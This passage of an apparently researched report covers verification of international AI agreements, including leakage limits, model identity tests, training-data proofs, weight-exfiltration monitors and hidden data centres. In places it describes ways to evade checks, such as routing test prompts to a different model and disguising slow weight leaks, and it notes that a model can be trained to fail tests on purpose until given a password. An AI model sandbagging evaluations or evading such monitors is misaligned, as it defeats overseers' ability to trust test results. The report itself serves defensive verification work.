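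1 + 1,000 + 499,500 + 166,167,000 = 166,667,501,

which can carry only about 27 bits. A dishonest cluster would then need ten such series to send out one 256-bit key. Even this may be too much, since Cankaya warns that a leak of fewer than ten bits could matter when the machines handle model weights and customers' data.

Honest disagreements between clusters also count toward the limit on faults. Three different clusters will agree on hashes, but they may differ in whether they classify a borderline prompt as attack or defence. If they disagreed in 1% of audits, 1,000 audits would produce about ten faults. The two governments would have to investigate constantly or raise the limit, and raising it would let more information out.

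| | Trusted execution environment | Zero-knowledge proof | Joint room |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a side must trust | The manufacturer and whoever guards the machine | The mathematics and its own checking software | Its own cluster, simple optical parts and the guards |
| What can leak | Everything, if an attack succeeds | The architecture, perhaps something through timing | The agreed answers and a few bits through faults |
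| Cost | Low, since recent AI chips include it | Roughly 40 to 1,000 times the plain computation for each sample | Perhaps three server racks per site, plus guards |
| Readiness | On sale | Research prototypes | Design only |

### What today's hardware allows

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack and colleagues at Oxford and elsewhere, tests its proposals against four pessimistic assumptions, then judges which agreements states could verify. It assumes that developers can train large models across many small sites with little loss, that better methods rapidly increase what a given amount of computing can do, that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to cover that work.

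| Agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge of AI risks, or supplying chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pooling resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Rules on computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Rules on AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

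The agreements that states could verify today resemble older ones on nuclear energy or shared institutions, and don't require anyone to open records of secret computations. One scheme in the Oxford report would check compliance with rules on what data centres compute by combining special-purpose recording devices with a separate data centre that both sides have verified. A single shared centre would be easier to guard than a room at every site, but owners would have to send their secrets there, which Cankaya's design avoids.

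### Six layers with shared weak points

Since every method has weaknesses, Baker and colleagues propose using several at once. Drawing on the literature and 18 expert interviews, they describe six "largely independent" layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own.

| Layer | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Records made by the chips | A dishonest supplier |
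| Network taps | Data passing between chips | An untapped connection, sabotaged analysis computers |
| Analog sensors | Power use and similar measurements | A disguised workload, sabotaged analysis computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | A small, loyal team |
| Interviews | Answers from staff | A small, loyal team that lies well |
| National intelligence | Spying and intercepted messages | Good concealment |

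If each layer had a 50% chance of missing a violation and the chances were independent, all six would miss it once in 64 times, or 1.6%. But if there were also a 10% chance of a single failure that disabled every layer, the chance of missing the violation would be 0.1 + 0.9/64, or about 11%, and adding more layers of the same kind could never bring it below 10%.

Some of the six layers fail independently. For example, a back door in a chip doesn't affect a power meter outside it, and an engineer's loyalty doesn't affect a hash. Others can fail together. Baker and colleagues would use small trusted clusters to analyse the data from both the taps and the sensors, so sabotaging those clusters could defeat both layers. Whistleblower programmes and interviews both depend on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

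Most of the redundancy is also not available yet. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the chip, tap and sensor layers until researchers make substantial progress. The three layers that rely on people are closest to ready, but nobody knows how well they would work.

Zero-knowledge proofs and the joint room also share a weakness if both start from the tap's hashes. If some traffic bypassed the tap, a proof and three honest clusters would all correctly confirm an incomplete record. An undeclared data centre would evade all three of the chip, tap and sensor layers, because the verifier would have no devices there and no hashes to check.

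## Checking model weights without seeing them

An inventory can't show that someone has copied a file of model weights, because the original stays where it was and the opening and closing stocks match. By contrast, taking 25 kg of uranium from a store leaves 25 kg less, which a good enough inventory will show. A hash can't reveal that weights were copied either, because a perfect copy has the same hash as the original.

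A verifier can still check other claims a developer might make about weights: that the model now in service is the one inspectors tested (identity), that it came from a declared training run (origin), that it passed agreed tests (properties), or that the weights have never left the site (custody). Each claim needs its own evidence, because a model can pass every test even if someone has stolen a copy and is running it elsewhere.

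### Is this the model the inspectors tested?

The simplest evidence of identity is a commitment to the weights, such as a SHA-256 hash of the file. SHA-256 reads the file in 64-byte blocks and mixes each block into a 256-bit running value through 64 rounds of shifting and adding. Flipping one bit in the file changes a few bits of the running value, those change others in the next round, and by the last round about half of the 256 bits have changed. SHA-256 then uses the running value to process the next block, so the change carries through to the final hash.

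Rounding the weights to save memory and replacing the whole model both produce an unrelated hash. The hash therefore can't show how much has changed, and the developer has to commit to every version it uses. The commitment also has to cover everything else that affects the model's answers, because a developer can leave the main file untouched and load a small second file of adjustments that changes the model's behaviour.

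A matching file on a disk doesn't prove that the servers are using it. Re-execution and zero-knowledge proofs can connect an answer to committed weights, but both need the provider's cooperation. A customer who sees only the answers has to analyze them statistically.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two piles of answers to the same prompts, one from a trusted copy of the model and one from the service under test. They measure how similar two answers are by counting the positions where both have the same token. The distance between the piles is

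average similarity within the trusted pile + average similarity within the service's pile − 2 × average similarity between the piles.

Suppose two trusted answers share 6 tokens on average, and so do two answers from the service. If a trusted answer and a service answer also share 6 on average, the distance is 6 + 6 − 2 × 6 = 0. If they share only 5, the distance is 6 + 6 − 2 × 5 = 2. To check whether a distance of 2 could be due to chance, the tester can pool the answers and randomly split them into two groups many times, recomputing the distance each time. The service fails the test if the real distance is larger than 95% of the recomputed ones, so the test wrongly fails about 5% of honest services.

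| Change to the model | How often the test noticed |
|---|---|
| Weights rounded to fewer bits, or a hidden statistical mark added to the text | 77.4% (median), with about ten answers per prompt |
| Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples | More than half the time, even after a single pass through the examples |
| A different model | Almost always, but only about 75% of the time for some pairs within Meta's Llama family |

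The test was much worse at detecting weights that had been reduced only from 32 bits to 16, a change that barely affects the answers. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues ran the test on 31 commercial services offering Llama models, at less than $1 each, and it flagged 11. One or two false alarms would have been normal if none of the services had changed anything, so most of the 11 probably had.

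Results also depend on the model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that a simple text classifier recognised compressed versions of the 70-billion-weight Llama-3 model with an AUC of 1.00 for 4-bit weights and 0.99 for 8-bit weights. For the 8-billion-weight model, the scores were 0.53 and 0.45, no better than guessing.

Some providers serve a different model from the one they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined companies that resell access to well-known models. One reseller's "GPT-5" gave answers to maths and science questions that differed measurably from those of the official service. The paper warns that passing such a test doesn't certify a service, because the test covers only the sampled answers. A provider that recognises the test prompts can send them to the right model and everything else to a cheaper one.

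The method also needs a trusted set of reference answers, which is easy to get for a published model and hard for a secret one. Gao and colleagues note that the reference answers can come from the same service at an earlier date. Inspectors could therefore keep a sample of answers from the day of the official test and compare later answers with it, without handling the weights.

### Which data, and which training run?

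Shavit's transcript scheme left open how to stop a developer from inventing a false training history that ends in the right weights. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) offered two partial answers.

One method ties the training run to its data. The developer hashes every item in the data set, combines the hashes with a number it chooses, and uses the result as the seed for both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one character in one document changes both. To swap in an innocent data set afterwards, the developer would have to find one whose seed happens to produce the same finished model.

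The other uses a habit of models in training. A model predicts a passage unusually well just after training on it, and this advantage fades as training continues. Choi and colleagues measure it as

memorisation = average error on text kept out of training − error on the passage.

If the developer says that it used certain documents between the sixth and seventh saved copies of the weights, memorisation of those documents should peak at the seventh copy. In experiments with GPT-2, a model of 124 million weights, this pattern was missing from copies made by blending two others. A gap in the pattern also showed that one training history had been joined from two separate runs. Testing 1% of the data this way takes about 1.3% as much computing as the training did.

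The memorisation test can't find data that the developer never mentions, since the verifier has no text to try. Rerunning the right segment reveals such additions. When Choi and colleagues added 5% computer code to the data for one segment, the rerun produced measurably different weights. But a verifier can practically rerun only a few segments, and a modest addition to a few others would go undetected. That could be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour. The method also doesn't work for reinforcement learning. It requires the developer to show the verifier its data, weights and code, so Choi and colleagues suggest doing the checks on an isolated cluster that both sides trust.

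*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) moves the checking into the training run. Before and after every step, a monitoring program on the trainer's machines records a fingerprint of the weights, which is a much smaller table of numbers calculated from them. The program also records a hash of the data, signs each record so that nobody can alter the sequence later, and replays some steps at random. A trainer who changes only a few weights will almost certainly change the fingerprint, and changes to many weights are harder to get past a replay.

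In tests on models with up to 2 billion weights, the system added at most 19% to the training time. A verifier can use the finished record to check whether a given document was in the training data. Because the program replays only a sample of the training steps, it rarely catches a small violation. If it replays one step in 100, a trainer who falsifies 300 steps has about a 5% chance of escaping detection, while one who falsifies a single step has a 99% chance.

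The practical version relies on the trainer being unable to alter or imitate the monitoring program, whose code Liu and Sharma deliberately made hard to read. That may be enough for comparing research papers, the use they had in mind, but a government with a good intelligence service would have far more time and skill to reverse-engineer the program. In both settings they consider, the verifier also has the finished model, so the scheme doesn't yet suit secret weights.

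A zero-knowledge proof of the whole run would remove the need to trust the program. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a design in which the developer commits to its data and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. Auditors can later ask questions about either. The obstacle is the time it takes to generate proofs. According to *zkLLMPoT*, an earlier system named Kaizen needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a small image-recognition network. At that speed, proving the 18,000 steps of the GPT-2 run would take 188 days, and GPT-2 is tiny by current standards.

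Even a perfect proof of origin covers only the weights that the developer presents. It can't show that the developer never trained another model.

### Hidden weights, hidden questions

A trusted execution environment can hide the developer's weights from the tester and the tester's questions from the developer. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes also publishing the signed results of such tests in a register, so that users can check whether the model serving them is one that passed. A typical test would go like this:

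1. Both sides read the test program and agree on it.
2. The developer encrypts the weights, and the tester encrypts the questions and the marking scheme.
3. The processor attests that it is running the agreed program, and each side releases its key to the protected area.
4. The program hashes the weights, puts the questions to the model and marks the answers.
5. Only the score and the hashes come out, with the processor's signature.

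The hash in the signed result ties the tested properties to a specific set of weights. If the servers later run weights with a different hash, the score doesn't apply to them. MIRI's *Summary*, a 2026 guide from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to Scher and Thiergart's report, points out that such a mismatch could expose a developer who submitted a weaker model for testing.

The prototype in *Attestable Audits* ran ordinary benchmarks on Llama-3.1 and showed that the procedure works. But the model's weights were already public, so nobody had a reason to attack the procedure.

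For the proofs of test scores in *zkLLMPoT*, the developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the questions, so the developer can't train the model to pass. But the developer still sees the questions, so the auditor needs new ones each time. The auditor can also choose what to measure, such as how often the model refuses harmful requests or how differently it treats two groups of people.

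Neither method makes the test itself any better. Suppose an agreement says that a model may answer at most 20% of a certain class of dangerous questions, and a model answers 30 out of 200, or 15%. The standard error is

√(0.15 × 0.85 / 200) ≈ 2.5 percentage points,

so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 20%. The model could also have learned to fail on purpose. A developer can train a model to answer dangerous questions only after a secret password, and the hardware would then correctly sign a misleading score. Choi and colleagues give this kind of concealment as a reason to verify training data as well, because an auditor who knows what a model has read can choose better questions. MIRI's view is that evaluators were still falling behind the models' abilities in 2026.

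### How long a theft would take

Since a missing copy leaves no trace in the inventory, a verifier has to watch the ways out. The size of the weights helps here, because a large model takes up hundreds of gigabytes. The time a thief needs is

days = size of the weights ÷ (permitted daily output × share of it that can carry hidden data).

A model with 400 billion weights of two bytes each takes up 800 GB. If its site may send out 100 GB a day and no one checks the contents, all of that output could be stolen weights. The token checks by Rinberg and colleagues left less than 0.5% of the capacity for hidden data.

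| | Full weights, 800 GB | Rounded to 4 bits, 200 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on volume only | 8 days | 2 days |
| Limit plus checks that leave 0.5% | 1,600 days | 400 days |

A thief would probably take the rounded version, which works nearly as well. If ten sites run the same model and the thief controls servers at all of them, each site has to leak only a tenth of it, and the theft takes 40 days instead of 400. The limit therefore has to cover all the sites together. It also can't be lower than the volume of legitimate answers, so it rises with the number of customers.

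Slowing a leak of model weights is useful even if it doesn't stop the leak. Rinberg and colleagues distinguish leaks that are too fast to stop, leaks that take days or weeks and so leave time to respond, and leaks so slow that the model is out of date by the time the thief has all of it. Their limits on leakage hold only if the weights can leave only through the model's output, the logs are complete, and the thief can't predict which answers the verifier will recheck.

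A thief who leaks the weights slowly can also hide among honest errors. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) found that between 41% and 87% of honest answers, depending on the model, contained at least one token that differed from the rerun, so an alarm for every mismatch would be useless. The paper's monitor keeps a running score that starts at 1, rises after answers with more suspicious mismatches than usual, and falls after normal ones. It raises an alarm when the score reaches 200. If the traffic is honest, the chance of this ever happening is at most 1 in 200, however long the monitor runs. Allowing for errors in setting up the monitor raises that limit to 1%.

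In simulations with four models, the monitor raised no false alarms and caught every leak by an attacker who didn't know the random numbers used to pick tokens, typically within 6 to 14 answers. Attackers who knew the numbers could imitate honest errors more closely, and some of their slower leaks went unnoticed for all 250 answers of the test. Leaks that slow might make copying a whole model impractical, but they could still carry a small secret.

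These measures protect an owner from theft. If a rival government were the verifier, it would suspect the owner, who controls the logs, disks and doors. The verifier would need its own taps and guards in place before training finished, because monitoring would never cover copies made before it began.

### Descendants and published copies

Fine-tuning a model changes its hash completely, so a rule that relies on hashes treats the fine-tuned copy as a new model. Statistical tests can show that the copy's answers differ from the original's, but not where the copy came from. Gao and colleagues found that models from the same family tend to answer more alike than models of the same size, so similar answers suggest that two models are related but don't prove it. Comparing the two sets of weights inside protected hardware would give stronger evidence, because light fine-tuning changes most weights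 only slightly.

An honest developer can declare the fine-tuning and let the verifier check it, which takes far less work than checking the original training. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system in which the provider records hashes of intermediate values, and the client recomputes blocks of its choice in a trusted execution environment. Test results from before the fine-tuning still wouldn't apply to the fine-tuned model, since a little fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals.

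A developer can train a new model on an older model's answers, which is called distillation. No weights leave the site, so comparing hashes or weights wouldn't reveal the link between the two models. Output limits hardly help, because ten billion tokens of answers come to about 40 GB, well within the 100 GB a day in the example above, and they look like ordinary business. A proof of training data would show that the new model learned from certain texts, but not whether the older model wrote them. A verifier with access to records for both models could search the older model's logged answers for passages that appear in the new model's training data. This would fail if the developer had paraphrased the answers or collected them through customers whose logs the verifier couldn't open.

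**A published model.** Identity is the easiest claim to check for an open-weight model, which anyone can download, because every verifier can have a reference copy. Anyone can also test the model's properties. But publication doesn't reveal the training data, and it makes any claim of custody meaningless. According to MIRI, no existing defence can stop a determined person with the weights from getting round the behaviour the developer trained into them. An agreement could require developers to have their models tested before publication, but published weights couldn't be recalled.

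## Sites and stocks that were never declared

Inspectors who check only what has been declared can miss a model that a developer did not submit or a data centre that a country did not mention. Iraq hid a nuclear weapons programme in this way. It had accepted inspection of all its nuclear material, and IAEA visits to its declared sites found no sign of the programme. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers found that Iraq had been developing ways to enrich uranium, experimenting with reprocessing and designing a bomb. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, some of this work took place close to the research facilities that inspectors had been visiting.

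The earlier inspections had tested whether Iraq's declaration was correct, but not whether it was complete. *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020) explains that the agency had no procedure for finding a programme without obvious links to a declared facility. It could in principle demand a special inspection elsewhere in the country, but it didn't know where to look.

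### After Iraq

Under its existing agreements, the IAEA began taking environmental samples at declared facilities, asking for building designs earlier, making unannounced inspections and analysing all the information it could get about a state, eventually including satellite images. It needed new legal powers for other changes, such as gaining access to places beyond the declared facilities and getting reports on nuclear-related manufacturing and trade. The Additional Protocol supplied those powers. By 2020, 54 of the 63 states with full inspection agreements and nuclear facilities had a protocol in force.

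This reopened the argument about secrecy that the model agreement of 1971 had largely settled. To learn what a centrifuge workshop makes, an inspector has to look at its products and machines, which are the very things being kept secret. Managed access solved part of this problem.

The inspectors also came to depend on intelligence from other governments. The IAEA isn't an intelligence organisation, and the Office of Technology Assessment expected the inspectors' success in finding hidden sites to depend heavily on what member states chose to share. An accused state can't examine the sources behind this intelligence and may call it a pretext.

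### How small a data centre can hide

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examined how small a data centre must be to blend in with ordinary buildings. The main clue that a building is a data centre is its cooling equipment.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling | Where else it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Rarely on a building this small, about 2,000 m² |
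| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | 43% of US commercial buildings |

Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program that searches satellite images for data centres. In its test, it found every site above 10 MW and missed all four below that size. Nobody had tried to hide these sites. They think it would be difficult to hide a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, but that even a site that large could not be ruled out if someone deliberately concealed it.

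Satellites are better at following a known site than at finding a new one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares pictures of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with its builder's announcements. The builder said in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but pictures from that month show unfinished foundations. Photographs taken from an aeroplane over xAI's Colossus site in Memphis showed 35 gas turbines, although the company had been offered permits for only 15. The analysts already knew the locations of both sites.

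Electricity records have the same weakness as satellite pictures. A data centre draws steady power day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and many factories, and a 0.1 MW site does not stand out among millions of mid-size customers. A site with its own generators may not appear in the records at all.

A state could also build a data center underwater, where the sea would carry the heat away. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers this feasible for 100,000 H100-equivalents, though only under demanding conditions. The best time to detect such a site is during construction, because the pressure vessels come from only a few companies and the ships that lay power cables can be tracked. Sites in underground mines would be much easier to maintain than underwater ones.

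### Paper trails and people

Building a data centre leaves records in many places. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a forum post modelled on how banks look for money laundering, suggests combining building permits, grid connection requests, job advertisements and water use. One odd record is weak evidence, but a warehouse that orders a large transformer and advertises for network engineers deserves a closer look. Baker and colleagues also propose auditing companies' cash flows, although a state can forge the documents.

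People are harder to control than documents, and a large AI project needs many of them. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94%. With 30 people it would be 26%, and if those 30 were chosen for loyalty and each had a 0.1% chance of reporting, it would be 3%. AI systems that take over engineering work would further reduce the number of people needed.

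A potential whistleblower has to reach the verifier without the employer noticing. Baker and colleagues propose that companies regularly send relevant employees to an office the verifier controls, where every visit lasts the same amount of time, so nobody can tell who talked. There, employees could read the company's declarations about their own work and say whether the declarations are true. Both sides would agree on the questions in advance, and the company could ask its staff afterwards whether the verifier had pressed them for trade secrets.

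Whistleblowers can also be wrong or dishonest. An Iraqi defector known as Curveball described mobile biological weapons laboratories that didn't exist, and the United States used his story in its case for invading Iraq in 2003. Baker and colleagues suggest paying rewards only for reports that someone can confirm independently.

| Method | What it costs in confidentiality | Detection record |
|---|---|---|
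| Satellite images | Location and rough capacity, with or without consent | Good above 10 MW if nobody hides the site |
| Power records | Output patterns of many unrelated businesses | Little evidence against deliberate concealment |
| Purchase and bank records | Suppliers, prices, expansion plans | Have helped expose chip smuggling |
| Staff interviews | What employees know, within agreed questions | Long used in arms control, but depend on how well people lie |
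| Whistleblowers | The same, plus a risk of malicious reports | Strong in US financial enforcement, unproven against a state's secret AI project |
| National intelligence | Anything the spies can reach | Often gave the IAEA its leads, but badly wrong about Iraq in 2003 |

Even a data centre's location can be sensitive, because data centres can be attacked. In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East (Brookings, *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*).

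### The chips sold before anyone counted

Tracing chips from the factory, as Scher and Thiergart recommend, avoids the difficulty of finding small or scattered sites. But it does not cover chips sold before tracing begins. These chips form an unknown opening stock, equivalent to the beginning physical inventory (PB) in the nuclear material balance equation.

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's figures to estimate how large a hidden cluster could be. Of 20.2 million AI chips produced, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them, but the sites it had identified held only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. This limit is reliable only if known owners are honest, because a company that cooperates with its government could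 hide chips it is known to have bought.

The calculation of what could be hidden is

hidden chips = chips sold − chips declared − chips scrapped.

Suppose analysts believe that factories sold 20 million chips before monitoring began, give or take 2%, or 400,000. Owners declare 19 million, which inspectors count. Owners also report having scrapped 1 million, and the records support this figure only to within 20%, or 200,000. The books balance exactly, but if the two errors are independent, the combined uncertainty is

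√(400,000² + 200,000²) ≈ 450,000 chips.

The verifier can therefore rule out only a hidden stock larger than that. If the hidden chips were H100s running at 40% of their top speed, and their owner could connect them, a stock of that size could perform 1.4 × 10^27 operations in 90 days. The treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. About 320 H100s could break the lowest limit in 90 days, so the verifier would have to know the opening stock to within 0.0016% to enforce it.

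No estimate of past sales will be that good. The smuggling estimates alone span more than a million H100-equivalents. Manufacturers' lists of serial numbers would help, because inspectors could ask for each missing chip by number. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* proposes that the parties locate and start tracking a very large share of existing chips on the day an agreement begins. It also argues that a network spread across tens of thousands of small sites would need technicians at each one, any of whom might report it.

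The problem changes over time because chips wear out and software improves. For illustration, the next table assumes that each year 10% of the hidden chips fail, the monitored stock doubles, and training methods become three times as efficient.

| Years after monitoring begins | Hidden chips still working | Share of all chips | Chips needed today to match them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 450,000 | 2.3% | 450,000 |
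| 2 | 365,000 | 0.5% | 3.3 million |
| 5 | 266,000 | 0.04% | 65 million |

Undeclared chips from old stock soon become a minor worry if the agreement aims to stop a violator from overtaking everyone else, unless it also caps production. But they become more dangerous every year if the aim is to keep anyone from building a particular dangerous system. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could prevent such a system indefinitely, and see verification partly as a way to gain time to prepare defences.

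Ageing also lets owners hide working chips by reporting them as failed. If owners report that 1.9 million declared chips failed in a year and 1% of those reports are false, 19,000 working chips join the hidden stock. To prevent this, inspectors would have to see the dead chips and watch them being destroyed.

How much uncertainty to accept is a political decision. In 1963 the United States wanted about seven inspections a year to check whether suspicious tremors were nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered three. According to War on the Rocks, neither number came from a technical expert. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, which were the ones that needed intrusive inspection.

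### A fault or a cheat

In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya notes that a hash may fail to match because of an evasion attempt, a software mistake or a cosmic ray that flipped one bit. The agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every mismatch as a violation, but a cheat can pass off violations as malfunctions if the verifier accepts every excuse. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to test the system before using it, to learn what errors occur when no one is cheating.

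Knowing the normal error rate helps the parties detect repeated cheating, because the extra mismatches accumulate. Suppose honest equipment produces ten mismatches a month, and a cheat adds three. The standard deviation for one month is about √10, or 3.2, so 13 mismatches look normal. Over a year, the expected number is 120 with a standard deviation of about 11, so the cheat's 156 is more than three standard deviations too high. But an owner who lets its equipment run badly during the trial period raises the baseline and can hide more cheating later, so the parties would have to investigate the causes of errors during the trial as well as count them.

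When a discrepancy remains unexplained, Baker and colleagues suggest a series of increasingly severe responses.

| Response | What the accused state gives up |
|---|---|
| Request for clarification | An explanation, ideally to a permanent joint commission |
| Focused investigation | More samples, interviews and visits at the suspicious site |
| More intrusive checks | Fuller test results, then access to records, first for its own employees and finally for the verifier |
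| Precautionary pause | The use of some or all of its AI computers while the investigation continues |
| Partial penalty | Some of the benefits of the agreement |

A state that refuses to open its records could offer to switch off its machines instead. A pause is expensive but discloses almost nothing, and it works only for machines the verifier knows about.

### "That site is military"

The IAEA tried to use a procedure of this kind in North Korea in the early 1990s. Its inspectors found evidence that the country had produced plutonium it hadn't declared, and asked for more information and access to two sites that appeared to store nuclear waste. North Korea said the sites were military and unrelated to its nuclear programme. In February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection. North Korea refused, and the Board of Governors found it in breach of its safeguards agreement.

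In theory, managed access could have met the objection, because North Korea could have covered any military equipment around the waste while inspectors took the samples they needed. But if the suspicion was right, North Korea was hiding the waste itself, and covering that would also have hidden the evidence.

The dispute led to a 1994 agreement with the United States, under which North Korea froze its plutonium reactor and reprocessing plant while the IAEA monitored them. The agreement put off inspection of North Korea's past production for years. The freeze stopped known production without exposing the disputed sites, but it left the opening stock of plutonium unknown. The agreement broke down in 2002 before inspectors could determine the size of that stock.

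A similar dispute over computing might begin with a military building that draws 12 MW and has cooling towers on a small plot. The accused state could let inspectors enter a few randomly chosen rooms, with screens and cabling covered, to see whether the racks hold AI chips. If they do, inspectors could add the serial numbers to the register without learning what the chips compute. If the state refuses entry, a meter on the power line outside could confirm that it has switched the machines off, provided the building has no generators inside.

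Baker and colleagues note that an agreement can make refusing access a violation, so the verifier doesn't have to prove what is in the building. An honest state with an important secret might still refuse, and would then face the same penalty as a cheat. The IAEA can refer a refused nuclear inspection to the UN Security Council, but the United States and China can each veto a resolution there. In an agreement between those two, the accuser would have to impose its own penalties or stop complying as well.
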